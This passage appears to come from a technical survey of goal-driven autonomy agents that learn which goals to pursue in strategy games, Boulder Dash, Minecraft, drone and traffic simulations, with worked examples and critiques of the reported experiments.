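T-ARTUE can miss something new in an otherwise familiar situation, even though it looks safest in this comparison because it can ask for help. Powell and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to resume its cargo run after a storm. In a similar situation, a nearby ship asks for assistance, but the agent doesn't treat the call as an important difference and continues its cargo run. The teacher has to correct it afterwards.

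The similarity formula helps explain this. It counts how many of the stored case's facts hold now, and the distress call isn't one of those facts, so it doesn't lower the score. If every weighted fact in the stored case still holds, the similarity is 1, which would make the chance of a question zero before the adjustment for intensity.

The other agents would probably sail past as well if nobody had given them an example of a distress call. An agent with hand-written rules would have no rule for it. The trace method would ignore the call unless the designer had included distress calls among the numbers in the state. A TF-tree would contain no test for it, so the ship would follow the same branch as on any other voyage.

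T-ARTUE could detect this case with an extra check. It already compares the observed state with the expected one, so it could ask the teacher whenever the discrepancy contains a type of fact that appears in none of its stored cases. The check would have to ignore exact positions and speeds, because those are new almost every time. It would also miss familiar facts that need a different response than before, such as a distress call that an enemy is using as bait.

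## Learning which goal to choose from reward

T-ARTUE and MIDCA both depend on people who know the right goal for a situation. An agent that learns from reward needs only a score, and it learns by trial and error which goals increase that score.

### From supplied cases to learned values

CB-gda, the 2010 agent with hand-filled case bases for expectations and goals, already had a suitable structure. In a team game, it outperformed both a rule-based GDA agent and an agent that could only replan. But if one of its cases contained a poor goal, the agent would keep adopting that goal.

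LGDA keeps both case bases and learns what goes in them. The first is its expectation case base of outcome probabilities. The second holds the value of switching to goal g′ when discrepancy d arises while the agent is pursuing goal g:

Q((g,d), g′)

LGDA learns these values with the ordinary Q-learning formula, using the pair (g,d) as the situation and the next goal as the action.

People supply the list of goals and a policy for each one, but they don't tell the agent what the goals are for. Jaidee and colleagues give the example of a goal called "divide and conquer", whose policy might send one group of units in from the north and another from the south. LGDA learns only how the score tends to change after it switches to that policy, and has no description of the manoeuvre itself.

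The two-type Wargus battle used earlier to illustrate discrepancies shows one pass through the loop:

1. The agent's current goal is to attack the enemy units with the most hit points first. The state is (2, 2, 1, 2), and the agent takes the action that this goal's policy gives.
2. It expects (2, 2, 0, 2) but observes (1, 2, 1, 2), so the discrepancy d is the match pattern (false, true, false, true).
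3. It looks up the Q-values stored for its current goal and this pattern. Usually it takes the next goal with the highest value, and otherwise it picks one at random.
4. It follows the new goal's policy and uses the resulting reward to update the value of the switch.

(One passage in the workshop paper swaps the two probabilities in step 3, so that the agent would nearly always choose at random. The description of the experiments has them the right way round.)

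The reward is the change in the agent's score minus the enemy's. Suppose the stored value of the switch was 10. The agent then gains 5 points on the enemy, and at the next discrepancy its best available switch has a value of 12. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the new value is

10 + 0.2 × (5 + 0.9 × 12 − 10) = 11.16

The switch turned out slightly better than expected, so the agent becomes slightly more likely to repeat it.

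The pair (g,d) doesn't include the state of the battle. If the agent unexpectedly loses an archer, it looks up the same values whether it is winning by seven units to two or losing by the same margin. Each value is therefore an average over all the battles in which the pattern occurred. Leaving out the state keeps the table small. With five unit types in each army, there are 1,023 possible patterns with at least one mismatch, and with five goals the agent has at most 25,575 values to learn.

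### The Wargus combat study

Jaidee and colleagues gave LGDA five goals, each of which is an order of attack.

| Goal | What its policy does |
|---|---|
| HiMaxHPTeam | Attacks units with the most hit points first (ballistae, then knights) |
| HiRangeTeam | Attacks units with the longest range first (ballistae, then archers and mages) |
| TypeDescendTeam | Attacks mages, then archers, knights, ballistae and footmen |
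| GoofyTeam | Gives each unit type its own list of targets, so that knights, for example, attack archers first |
| KamikazeTeam | Also gives each unit type its own list of targets |

The researchers ran battles with 8 units a side, which ended when a team reached 200 points, and battles with 32 a side, which ended at 1,000. LGDA trained against all five policies in each round, for 40 rounds in the smaller battles and 20 in the larger ones. Because the smaller battles ended quickly, they set ε to 0.3 there, compared with 0.1 in the larger ones, to make the agent try more goals.

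The experiments compared LGDA with two other agents. Retaliate used Q-learning to choose actions directly, without goals or expectations. RGDA was an ablation of LGDA that picked its next goal at random. The table shows LGDA's average advantage in points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Rival | 8 units a side | 32 units a side |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Retaliate | 14.3 ± 10.1 | 183.8 ± 49.9 |
| Random choice of goal | 17.2 ± 19.1 | 88.1 ± 110.1 |

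LGDA reliably beat Retaliate but not random choice, since both intervals in the second row include zero. Jaidee and colleagues argue that random choice did well because all five policies were competent. An agent can gain little from choosing goals well unless some of the available goals are bad. Suppose the five policies would score 100, 98, 97, 96 and 95 in some situation. Random choice would average 97.2, so always choosing the best policy would gain only 2.8 points. If the last policy scored 20 instead of 95, the gain would be 17.8 points.

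Some evidence suggests that LGDA did learn to choose. It beat random choice in the last 9 results on the smaller map and the last 7 on the larger one. If the agents were evenly matched, LGDA would have about a 0.2% chance of finishing with the first streak and a 0.8% chance of finishing with the second. The averages in the table appear to cover all of training, including the early rounds when LGDA knew very little, which would hide an advantage that developed late. Jaidee and colleagues' *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy* reports that LGDA significantly outperformed its ablations on simpler tasks.

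### Was Retaliate a fair opponent?

LGDA's win over Retaliate is weaker evidence than it looks, because LGDA started with five working policies while Retaliate had to learn how to fight. In the smaller battles, each of the 8 units can attack one of five enemy types or do nothing, which gives 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, team actions. With 6,400 states, a full table would need almost 11 billion Q-values, one for each combination of state and team action. Retaliate can't have tried more than a tiny fraction of these combinations.

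*RETALIATE* (Smith, Lee-Urban and Muñoz-Avila) describes an agent that controls a team of three players in the shooting game Unreal Tournament. Teams compete for three locations and score points for as long as they hold them. A state records only who owns each location (the agent's team, the enemy or nobody), so there are 27 states. An action sends each player to one of the locations, so there are also 27 actions, and the agent needs only 729 Q-values, one for each state-action pair. The agent made about 150 choices per game and usually had a winning policy before its first game ended. It played three fixed-strategy opponents in rotation and won 47 of 50 games.

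The reward in that game was the change in the team's lead, meaning the number of locations it held minus the number the enemy held. Smith and colleagues also set γ to 1, so later rewards counted as much as immediate ones. The rewards in a game therefore add up to the team's final lead. A policy that captures a location early gets the same total reward as one that captures it just before the end, although the first scores many more points. Retaliate won anyway, but a designer who copied this reward for a longer training run could get an agent with no incentive to capture locations early.

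A fairer test of LGDA would give the Q-learner the same five policies and let it choose among them based on the current state. In the smaller battles, it would need 6,400 × 5 = 32,000 values, not many more than LGDA's maximum of 25,575. If LGDA still won, its advantage would have to come from using discrepancies. The published comparison can't separate the benefit of using discrepancies from the benefit of starting with policies that work.

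### Reusing what worked before

If people don't supply the policies, the agent has to learn those too, and it can save time by keeping the ones that worked. Retaliate had only one Q-table and had to relearn it each time an opponent changed strategy, so it adapted slowly. In *Recognizing the Enemy*, Auslander, Lee-Urban and colleagues extended Retaliate into CBRetaliate, which stores whole Q-tables as cases.

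CBRetaliate saves its current table when it has been gaining points on its opponent. When it has been losing ground, it looks for a stored table from a similar situation and loads it if the similarity is above 0.75. It measures similarity using, among other things, the distance from each enemy player to each location and the fraction of recent time each team has owned each location. It waits at least 22 updates after saving or loading a table before it loads another, so a brief setback doesn't make it abandon a strategy it has just started.

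The researchers ran 15 series of seven games against an opponent that changed its strategy between games. The fourth, fifth and sixth games repeated the strategies of the first three. The table shows the average winning margin in games played to 100 points.

| Games | Retaliate | CBRetaliate | Difference |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1–3, new strategies | 49.9 | 56.0 | 6.1 |
| 4–6, the same strategies again | 51.3 | 59.3 | 8.0 |
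| 7, another new strategy | 53.0 | 58.4 | 5.3 |

Stored tables should help most against a strategy the agent has met before, but CBRetaliate's advantage in the repeated games was only slightly larger than in the first three. Auslander and colleagues also expected it to start the repeated games well, but a quarter of the way through, it was clearly ahead in the fourth game but not in the fifth or sixth. This is partly because the agent has to watch an opponent for a while before it can recognize the strategy, which uses up part of the game.

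GRL applies the same idea to goals. In *Learning and Reusing Goal-Specific Policies for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2012) call it the first GDA system that can learn and reuse a policy for each goal. Its cases store what to expect, which goal to pursue when the expectation fails, and which actions achieve that goal in a given state. It stores these because Q-learning alone needs a prohibitive number of games to learn a complex strategy game. GRL performed better than an earlier GDA agent and a reinforcement learning agent in two real-time games.

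Learning the policies makes the choice of goal more important, since an untrained policy can be very bad. It also makes the choice harder to learn. Suppose goal A's policy is worth 6 and can't get much better, while goal B's is worth 2 now but would be worth 10 after 50 uses. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 chooses B only 5% of the time, so it needs about 1,000 choices to discover that B is better. LGDA didn't have this problem because its policies never changed.

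### Dividing the work among unit classes

GRL could play only battles with a fixed number of units. In a full game of Wargus, players also gather gold and wood, construct buildings and train new units, so there are far more states and actions. *Case-Based Goal-Driven Coordination of Multiple Learning Agents* (Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2013) presents GDA-C, which handles this by giving each class of unit or building its own Q-learner. One of the 12 learners controls all the footmen, another all the archers, and another the barracks.

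If there are n classes, each with t states and m actions, the separate tables need n × t × m values. A single table with all the states and all the actions needs (n × t) × (n × m). The separate tables therefore save a fraction

1 − 1/n

of the memory, which is 50% for two classes, 80% for five and about 92% for GDA-C's twelve.

This calculation understates the saving because it adds up the classes' states, while a single agent that controlled everything would have to consider every combination of them. With three classes, each with 100 states and 5 actions, the separate tables hold 1,500 values and the single table in the formula holds 4,500. A table of every combination of states and actions would hold 125 million (500³).

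Learning is also faster because every unit of a class updates the same table, so ten footmen provide ten times as much experience as one. *CLASSQ-L* (Jaidee and Muñoz-Avila, 2020), a paper from a 2012 workshop, describes the version without goals, which serves as GDA-C's baseline. Its designers simplified the game by dividing gold into 18 levels, giving units broad actions such as "attack all the enemy's peasants", and assigning gathering work by a fixed rule rather than a learned one. On a small map, this agent beat each of five scripted opponents most of the time. The researchers had to put a forest between the two sides because without it the agent learned to attack with cheap soldiers at the start and won before its opponents had built an army.

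### Coordinating the learners

Separate learners can have trouble working together. Jaidee and colleagues argue that if every class learns its best policy, the combined policies are best for the whole army. That is true only if the best choice for one class doesn't depend on what the others do, which is rare in a battle.

Suppose the footmen and archers can each attack or wait. If both attack, the team gains 10 points. If only one class attacks, the team loses 5, and if both wait, nothing happens. Once both classes have learned to wait, neither has a reason to change. With ε = 0.1, the footmen attack by chance 5% of the time, so the team averages 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 5 = −4.25 points if the archers attack and −0.05 × 5 = −0.25 if they wait. The same calculation applies to the footmen.

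All the learners receive the same reward, so one class cannot gain at another's expense. *Modeling Unit Classes as Agents in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Jaidee and Munoz-Avila, 2021) attributes the coordination both to this shared reward and to a carefully crafted set of states and actions for each class, so the coordination is partly the designers' work.

GDA-C adds a layer that can change every class's policy at once. If it has stored a set of policies in which both classes attack, it can switch to that set without either class having to find its way there alone. At regular intervals, the agent compares its lead in total hit points with the earlier lead. If the lead has shrunk, the agent:

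1. notes which numbers in the state have fallen, which is the discrepancy;
2. updates the value of its current goal by Q-learning;
3. picks a new goal, usually the one with the highest value for this discrepancy;
4. loads that goal's policies for all 12 classes, which then continue to learn.

GDA-C learns goals but not expectations. When it follows a policy, it stores the last state it reaches as that policy's goal. It always expects that no number in the state will fall, an assumption its designers wanted to remove in later work. It doesn't explain discrepancies or keep a goal for later.

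### When changing goals helped

Jaidee and colleagues compared GDA-C with the same agent without the goal layer, which they call CLASSQL, on small, medium and large maps. They first tested both against the AI that comes with Wargus, which is a challenge for an average human player. Both beat it on every map, and GDA-C did so more often. They then had the two agents play each other:

| Map | Average length of a game | Result |
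|---|:---:|---|
| Small | 31 seconds | CLASSQL led at first, and GDA-C overtook it after about 115 rounds of training |
| Medium | 3 min 27 s | Even at first, then GDA-C quickly took the lead |
| Large | 11 min 28 s | CLASSQL won, and further training didn't change this |

Jaidee and colleagues think CLASSQL had learned a very good strategy for the large map, perhaps the best possible, so every change of goal moved GDA-C to a worse one. They suggest that GDA-C should stop changing goals at some point, but don't say how it would know when to do so.

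GDA-C's rule for changing goals may be part of the problem. The agent's lead can shrink temporarily even under a winning strategy, and a game on the large map lasts about 22 times as long as one on the small map. If the agent checks its lead equally often on both, it has about 22 times as many chances to abandon that strategy. The lead can also shrink because the enemy has trained new units, even if the agent's own plan is going well.

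GDA-C updates its goal values only when its lead has shrunk, so the values reflect a goal's losses but not its gains. A goal that usually produces gains but sometimes a heavy loss can end up with a lower value than one that repeatedly produces small losses. LGDA avoided this bias by updating its values after both gains and losses. GDA-C could avoid it too by updating the current goal's value at every check and keeping the rule for changing goals separate.

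### Choosing a goal from a detailed state

With Q-tables, designers have to leave most of the game out of the state, as LGDA does by using unit counts. In *Case-Based Goal Selection Inspired by IBM's Watson*, Dannenhauer and Muñoz-Avila tried another method of choosing goals, which can use as much of the state as the designer likes. Their method learns from a program's earlier choices, while LGDA and GDA-C learn from reward.

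Watson was a question-answering program that beat two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Thousands of small scoring programs rated how well the evidence supported each possible answer, and Watson combined their ratings. Dannenhauer and Muñoz-Avila built a version for Wargus with three scorers and seven goals. The scorers use the distance between the armies, the ratio of water to land between them, and the ratio of ranged units, such as archers, to melee units, which fight at close quarters. Each scorer gives each goal a score from 0 to 7, and the agent adds up the scores for each goal.

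In one scenario, each army had 6 ballistae, 4 rangers (a type of archer) and 12 footmen. The table lists the goals that scored above zero.

| Goal | Distance | Water | Unit types | Total |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Huddle together | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Attack the closest enemy | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Half the ranged units hold position | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| All ranged units hold position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
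| All units hold position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent therefore huddles, which puts the footmen around the ranged units to protect them.

People have to write the scorers, which takes a lot of expertise. Dannenhauer and Muñoz-Avila wanted to know whether an agent could use stored examples of the scorers' past choices instead. Each case in their second system holds the number of water tiles, land tiles and units of each type, together with the goal that the scorers picked. In a new battle, the agent finds the most similar case and adopts its goal. Terrain and units each count for half of the similarity.

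The researchers tested it on 48 hand-made battles. With 40 stored cases, it picked the same goal as the scorers almost 70% of the time, compared with 14% for a random choice among seven goals. But the scorers chose three of the goals much more often than the others, so an agent that always picked the most common one would also have beaten 14%. Each test used only the eight battles left out of the case base. The researchers ran five tests, which gives 40 trials and a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

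In the scenario above, the second system chose to spread out instead of huddling. Its closest case had the same terrain but differed by 2 ballistae and 8 rangers. Since the current army had only 4 rangers, the stored one must have had 12. The scorers rate huddling higher when melee units outnumber ranged ones, as they do here by 12 to 10, and spreading out higher when they don't. The two armies looked similar but were on opposite sides of this cutoff. A similarity score that counts every difference in numbers equally can't represent the cutoff, so the agent would need more cases near it.

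Spreading out did slightly better than huddling in that battle. Across all 48 battles, the case-based system with 40 cases did at least as well as the scorers 70% of the time. That figure includes about eight ties in which both systems chose the same goal as their opponent. The scorers also chose badly in some battles, and the case-based system copied those mistakes. If the agent stored the result of each battle with the case, it could learn from reward which of the scorers' choices to stop copying.

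### Evolving priorities

An agent with several goals needs to know which matters most when it can't pursue them all. Young and Hawes (2012), in *Evolutionary Learning of Goal Priorities in a Real-Time Strategy Game*, built a StarCraft agent with about 40 goals, most of them for producing a particular building or type of unit. The agent tries to pursue every goal that its resources allow. If it has enough resources for a factory or a second base but not both, for example, it builds whichever has the higher priority. They call the full list of priorities a priority profile.

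The agent first used a hand-written profile of priorities and won 53% of 10,000 games against StarCraft's built-in AI. Writing a profile is hard because the priorities depend on each other. For example, a high priority for marines is no use if the barracks that train them have the lowest priority.

Young and Hawes used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects candidates and changes them at random, to learn better profiles. It started from mutated copies of five handmade profiles. Every profile played on seven maps, and the next generation was based on those that scored best. The score was StarCraft's own, which counts resources, buildings and enemy losses, but with 30% more weight on destroyed enemy units and a 30% bonus for winning. They ran 1,000 generations, or just over 250,000 games, which took a network of computers around three weeks.

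LGDA trained on 200 games or fewer. It had only five goals to choose from and could learn from every discrepancy during a game. The genetic algorithm scored a whole profile by the results of complete games, so the score didn't show which of the 40 priorities had helped.

Young and Hawes then compared three versions of the agent on three maps that they hadn't used in training. One version kept the handmade profile. Another chose a learned profile at the start of each game, based on the map and the opponent's faction. The third could also change profiles during the game.

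| Version | 10,000 games | 300 games in EISBot's test |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Handmade profile | 53% | 54% |
| Learned profile, fixed for the game | 59% | 58% |
| Learned profiles, changed during the game | 68% | 66% |

With 10,000 games, the margin of error is about one percentage point. The learned profiles therefore added about 6 points, and being able to change them during a game added another 9.

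Unlike GDA-C, this agent tends to avoid large changes in strategy. It compares what it has seen in the game so far with the observations stored with each profile, then ranks the profiles by how much they should improve its score, how similar they are to the current profile, and how well the observations match. Young and Hawes favored similar profiles because an agent that switched between very different strategies after every new observation would never finish any of them. GDA-C's loss on the large map suggests that this preference is worthwhile, although the two agents played different games and nobody tested this agent without it.

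The hand-written EISBot won 73% of its games in the test used for the table's last column, so three weeks of evolution didn't produce a better player than Weber and colleagues' rules. The gap may be partly luck, since two equally good agents would differ by this much in about 6% of such comparisons. Young and Hawes attribute some of the gap to their agent's poor control of individual units, which the learning didn't affect.

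The version of the agent that changed profiles had an in-game score 109% higher than the handmade version's but won only 28% more games. A player can earn a high score in a long, busy game and still lose. The genetic algorithm included a bonus for winning but selected mainly for score, so some of what it learned probably raised the score without helping the agent win.

It also found strategies that its designers hadn't thought of. One profile gave priority to Goliaths, which are large walking machines with long-range guns, and to medics, who can't attack but can heal each other. Because the designers had programmed armies to stay close together as they moved, the medics ended up in a ring around the Goliaths. They healed each other while enemies tried to break through, and the Goliaths fired over them. The strategy depended on the movement rule as much as on the priorities, so it would have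 been hard to see why it worked from the learned profile alone.

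## Neural networks and prediction models that give goals to a planner

An agent that has learned which goal to choose still needs a way to reach it. LGDA used policies that people supplied, while GDA-C had to learn its own. In the systems in this section, a learned model proposes the goal, and a symbolic planner works out the actions from written descriptions of what each action does.

Lee, Katz and colleagues explain in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models* why planning and reinforcement learning suit each other. Planning is often efficient and easy to interpret, but somebody has to write a logical description of the domain, and noise can disrupt the result. Reinforcement learning needs only a reward and tolerates noise, but it takes a great deal of experience. If the planner handles the individual actions, the learner has far fewer choices to get right. People still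 have to describe the actions and usually decide which goals the learner can choose from.

### Choosing gems in Boulder Dash

Núñez-Molina, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *Goal Reasoning by Selecting Subgoals with Deep Q-Learning*, tested a neural network that picks subgoals for a planner (intermediate goals on the way to a final one) in several video games. On new levels, the network and planner together found good plans in much less time than the planner alone.

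A later, more detailed experiment used a single game, Boulder Dash. The player digs through a 13-by-26 grid of tiles and has to collect nine of the 23 gems and then reach the exit, in as few actions as possible. The researchers removed the enemies and stopped the boulders from falling, so a valid plan always worked. Even so, the nine gems can be chosen and ordered in about 297 billion ways.

The agent repeats four steps:

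1. It lists the available subgoals, which are the remaining gems and the exit, using a pattern that people wrote.
2. For each subgoal, the network estimates the cost of going there and then finishing the level.
3. The agent picks the subgoal with the lowest estimate, and the planner finds a path to it.
4. The agent carries out the whole plan before it chooses again.

The network takes a stack of seven grids as input and outputs one number. Six of the grids mark the positions of the player, exit, boulders, gems, walls and dirt, and the seventh marks the subgoal the network is rating. Because the subgoal is part of the input, the same network can rate any number of gems in any position, including positions that were not in its training data, whereas a Q-table would need a separate entry for each.

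The researchers trained the network with deep Q-learning. The training target for choosing subgoal g in state s is

target = l + γ × min Q(s′, g′)

where l is the length of the plan to g and s′ is the state after the agent has carried it out. The formula takes the minimum because these Q-values are costs. The researchers set γ to 0.7. Suppose gem A is 6 actions away and the best estimate from there is 40, while gem B is only 3 actions away but leaves an estimate of 50. The targets are 6 + 0.7 × 40 = 34 for A and 3 + 0.7 × 50 = 38 for B, so the agent should go to A. If the agent tries to leave before it has nine gems, the planner finds no plan and the target is a penalty of 200.

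The estimate discounts actions by a factor of γ = 0.7 per subgoal, so it can't be the length of the whole remaining plan, although the researchers describe it that way. An action five subgoals ahead counts for only 17% as much as an action now, so the estimate reflects little of how the network's choice affects the end of the level.

The training data came from an agent that chose subgoals at random in 200 levels. The researchers recorded 500 different choices from each level, or 100,000 in total.

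### How much the network contributed

The test used 11 new levels. Five came with the game, and the researchers designed the other six to be as hard as possible for the planner. They compared the combined system with random subgoals, with the planner alone under three search settings, and with a deep Q-learner that chose every action itself. The last column compares plan lengths on the levels that both methods solved.

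| Method | Levels solved | Seconds per solved level | Plan length (network and planner = 1) |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Network and planner | 11 | 0.5–1.6 | 1 |
| Random subgoals and planner | 11 | 0.3–1.0 | 2.5 |
| Planner alone, best-first search | 6 | 0.06–509 | 0.92 |
| Planner alone, hill-climbing | 7 | 0.04–813 | 0.87 |
| Planner alone, shortest plans only | 3 | 5–306 | 0.58 |
| Deep Q-learning alone | 1 | 1.9 | 22 |

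The planner had an hour per level. The deep Q-learner solved its one level in only one of ten attempts.

The time saved comes from splitting the task into subgoals, since random subgoals were just as fast. The network learned to make the plans shorter, but the comparison with random choice exaggerates how much. After its ninth gem, the random agent still picks from the other 14 gems and the exit, so on average it makes seven unnecessary trips before it leaves. If every trip takes about the same number of actions, an agent that chose gems at random but left on time would make 10 trips instead of 17 and use 59% as many actions as the random agent, while the network used 40% as many. About two thirds of the network's saving could come from leaving on time, and a third from choosing the right gems.

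The network's plans were also further from the shortest possible than the comparison with best-first search suggests. On the three levels where the planner found the shortest plan, the network's plans were 68% to 76% longer. Best-first search was also faster than the network on those levels, taking less than half a second on each. The combined system is worth using on levels that are too hard for the planner alone.

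The deep Q-learner and the network that chose subgoals saw a similar amount of play, although the deep Q-learner trained on a million samples and the subgoal network on 100,000. Each of the deep Q-learner's samples was a single action, while each choice of subgoal covered a whole plan. At the random agent's average of about 14 actions per trip, 100,000 choices represent about 1.4 million actions. The bigger difference is that the subgoal network has to make only about ten good choices per level, compared with about a hundred for the deep Q-learner.

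These results depend on a static environment. If boulders could fall, a plan might fail partway, and the network does not estimate that risk. The researchers propose training it to predict each subgoal's uncertainty as well as its cost.

### Copying an expert in Minecraft

In a preliminary report, Bonanno, Roberts, Smith and Aha (2016) trained a network to choose subgoals in Minecraft. According to *Deep Goal Reasoning* (Yuan and Munoz-Avila, 2021), the network takes a screenshot as input and picks the subgoal that an expert would pick. Bonanno et al.'s system, ActorSim, combines goal reasoning with hierarchical planning.

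The expert was a hand-coded procedure, so the network could at best reproduce already programmed decisions, as T-ARTUE did with its scripted teacher. The network could still be useful if the procedure relied on game information that an agent can't read directly from a screenshot. Learning from an expert also avoids the random exploration that the Boulder Dash network needed, but the network copies the expert's mistakes.

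The Minecraft network chose from the same set of subgoals in every game state. This is common in networks with one output per goal, and Yuan and Munoz-Avila point out that changing the set of goals in principle requires retraining on everything the agent has experienced. The Boulder Dash network avoids this by taking the subgoal as an input, though it would need retraining for a new type of object.

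### What a goal selector can't do without memory

Yuan and Munoz-Avila analysed a related two-level design from h-DQN, a 2016 system. A goal selector picks a goal, and an actor takes actions until it reaches that goal. Both levels normally learn. The researchers asked which sequences of states such an agent can produce if its goal selector sees only the current state, and which if the selector also remembers earlier states.

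The main example is a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 6. The agent starts in cell 3, and the episode ends when it reaches cell 0. It earns a reward of 1 if it has visited cell 6 at least twice by then, and 0.01 otherwise. A successful run is 3, 6, 5, 6, 0, which requires choosing cell 5 on the first visit to cell 6 and cell 0 on the second. A selector without memory can't do this, because it receives the same state both times and so makes the same choice.

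In general, a selector without memory cannot produce a run in which the same state is followed by two different ones, counting only the states where the selector makes a choice. Yuan and Munoz-Avila prove this with a formal grammar, a set of rules for rewriting strings, in which each run is a string of states. One kind of rule turns a state into a goal, and another turns that state and goal into the next state. The rules allow only one goal for each state and only one next state for each pair of state and goal, so two different successors would require two different goals for the same state, which contradicts the definition of a memoryless selector. A selector with memory can produce every run that a memoryless one can, since it does not have to use its memory, and it can also produce runs like the one above.

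The memory can be small. The paper's example stores up to three earlier states, but one is enough for the corridor. At cell 6, the selector sends the agent to cell 5 if it came from cell 3, and to cell 0 if it came from cell 5.

The proof assumes that learning has finished and that the selector and actor never choose at random. A memoryless selector that does choose at random can do fairly well. Each episode ended after 20 steps, which left time for at most five returns to cell 6. If the selector goes back with probability q each time, it succeeds with probability q − q⁶. This is highest at about q = 0.7, where the agent succeeds in 58% of episodes. The analysis also takes the state as given. If a designer added a visit count to the state, the selector could tell the two visits to cell 6 apart and wouldn't need memory.

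In the experiments, Yuan and Munoz-Avila gave every agent a hand-coded actor that always took the shortest path, so that only the goal selectors differed.

| Task | With memory | Without memory | h-DQN |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Corridor, average reward | 1 after 2,000 episodes | 0.013 after 10,000 | 0.116 after 10,000 |
| The same corridor seen as images from the game Doom, average reward | 0.835 | 0.029 | 0.006 |
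| Grid with three landmarks, returning to the start after each | Best policy after 14,000 episodes | Not found in 20,000 | Not found in 20,000 |

In the corridor, the agents without memory scored far below the 58% that random choice allows, so the limit in the proof doesn't fully explain their scores. Their training methods also failed to find the best policy available to them. An earlier version of the analysis, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Deep Goal Reasoning* (2020), states that it does not claim either design can solve arbitrary tasks or beat other deep reinforcement learning systems.

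A more serious limitation for a goal-driven agent is that the selector can't choose a new goal as soon as a discrepancy occurs. Yuan and Munoz-Avila note that existing systems of this kind skip discrepancy detection. The actor keeps control until it reaches the goal or has taken a fixed number of actions. A convoy agent that waited to reach its goal would sail to port before it could choose a goal for the unknown contact. The Boulder Dash agent also chooses a new subgoal only when its plan runs out. A designer could let a discrepancy interrupt the actor and serve as an extra input to the selector, much as LGDA looks up its next goal by discrepancy.

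### Subgoals that nobody listed

A network can also generate subgoals instead of choosing from a list. *Subgoal Search for Complex Reasoning Tasks* trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to propose several states that are a fixed number of steps ahead and closer to the solution. A classical search program then looks for a route through these states. This worked well on the puzzle game Sokoban, the Rubik's Cube and proving inequalities. EISBot's goals also lay a fixed number of steps ahead, but here the search can compare several proposals before the agent commits to one.

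Planners need goals in symbolic form, such as "the agent has gem 13", and people usually design those symbols. In *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Set-Based Reachability Analysis*, Zadem, Mover and Nguyen propose that the agent learn the symbols by grouping states. This is difficult because each group must preserve what matters about how the environment behaves. For instance, if an agent put both sides of a locked door in one group, a plan to reach that group could leave the agent on the wrong side.

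Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025) reverse the division of labour: an expert describes the overall structure of a task, a planner uses this description to produce subgoals, and a learned policy finds the actions that reach them. They designed the approach for continuous environments, where an accurate model of every movement is hard to write. A delivery robot's designer, for example, may know that the robot has to pass through a door before it can reach the lift, but not be able to describe how its wheels behave on carpet. In Boulder Dash, by contrast, it is easy to describe every action exactly but hard to work out the best order in which to collect the gems, so it makes sense to learn the goals and plan the actions.

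### Preparing for goals that have not appeared yet

All of these agents choose among goals they could pursue now. Pozanco, Fernández and Borrajo (2018) had an agent learn when new goals would appear, so that its planner could prepare for them. Pozanco's *Goal Reasoning for Autonomous Agents Using Automated Planning* (2020) describes the method in detail, using a simulated drone that receives requests to photograph cells on a ten-by-ten grid. Each request adds a one-point penalty for every time step it waits.

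Some requests arrive at random, and others follow a pattern. In the simplest test, a request appears at a volcano when both seismic activity and ground temperature reach 3, and both are always at 2 one step earlier. The drone records these readings for every cell and whether a request appeared there H steps later. It trains a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, on these records and retrains it at every step. When the classifier predicts a request, the agent adds it to the current goals, and the planner treats it like any other goal.

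Pozanco compared this with a drone that reacted only to actual requests, over 2,000 steps. The two performed equally until about step 350, when the learning drone had enough data to predict the volcano. After that it did better, and in some settings it saved about three steps of waiting per request. Predictions one or three steps ahead helped more than predictions five steps ahead. In another test, Pozanco moved the pattern from the volcano to a lake at step 850. The learning drone lost its advantage because it was still following the old pattern while it learned the new one, but it regained the advantage after about step 1,200.

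In a further test, the drone moved between predictions instead of waiting idly. It went to the point with the lowest average distance to the places where it had learned to expect requests, which reduced the total penalty further in all ten simulated problems.

### When an early start pays

This simulation has no penalty for moving, so an idle drone risks little by setting off early. Setting off early becomes risky when another request is already waiting.

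Suppose a field two steps east of the drone needs a photograph now, at a cost of 1 point per step. The volcano is three steps west, and with probability p it will erupt three steps from now. An eruption costs 3 points for every step it waits. The drone can:

- go to the volcano first, arriving just as the eruption would start, and reach the field at step 8, for a total cost of 8 whether or not the volcano erupts;
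- photograph the field at step 2 and then head for the volcano, arriving at step 7. The field costs 2 and an eruption would wait four steps, so the expected cost is 2 + 12p.

The two are equal when 2 + 12p = 8, or p = 0.5. Below that, the drone should go to the field first. The threshold depends on how much an eruption matters:

| Cost per step of an unanswered eruption | Expected cost of field first | Go to the volcano first if |
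|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | 2 + 4p | never |
| 3 | 2 + 12p | p is above 0.5 |
| 10 | 2 + 40p | p is above 0.15 |

Pozanco's planner doesn't make this calculation, because it receives predicted goals without their probabilities. If the planner treats an eruption as certain when the real probability is 0.3, it goes to the volcano, with a plan cost of 8, although going to the field first would average 5.6. Pozanco reports that anticipating goals never did worse than reacting to them, even with poor predictions. But in the noisiest test, a predicted request still appeared 60% of the time, which is above the threshold of 0.5 in this example. A planner that received the probability with each goal could also handle less reliable predictions.

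### Predicting traffic jams

Before the drone, Pozanco, Fernández and Borrajo applied the idea to traffic lights in *Urban Traffic Control Assisted by AI Planning and Relational Learning*. They used Tilde, the decision-tree program that MIDCA also uses, to predict which streets would have high traffic density. Each prediction becomes a goal to reduce the density on that street, and the planner overrides the normal traffic-light programs to achieve it.

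The tree learned from a simulated week of traffic in part of downtown Houston. It was right at least 93% of the time when it only had to distinguish high from low density. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often streets were congested, since always predicting low density would also be accurate if congestion was rare. The tree predicts high density in two cases. The first is when the street's density wasn't low at either of the last two readings, which mostly detects congestion that has already begun. The second is when a connected street was congested earlier and hasn't cleared, so the tree can predict congestion spreading from one street to the next.

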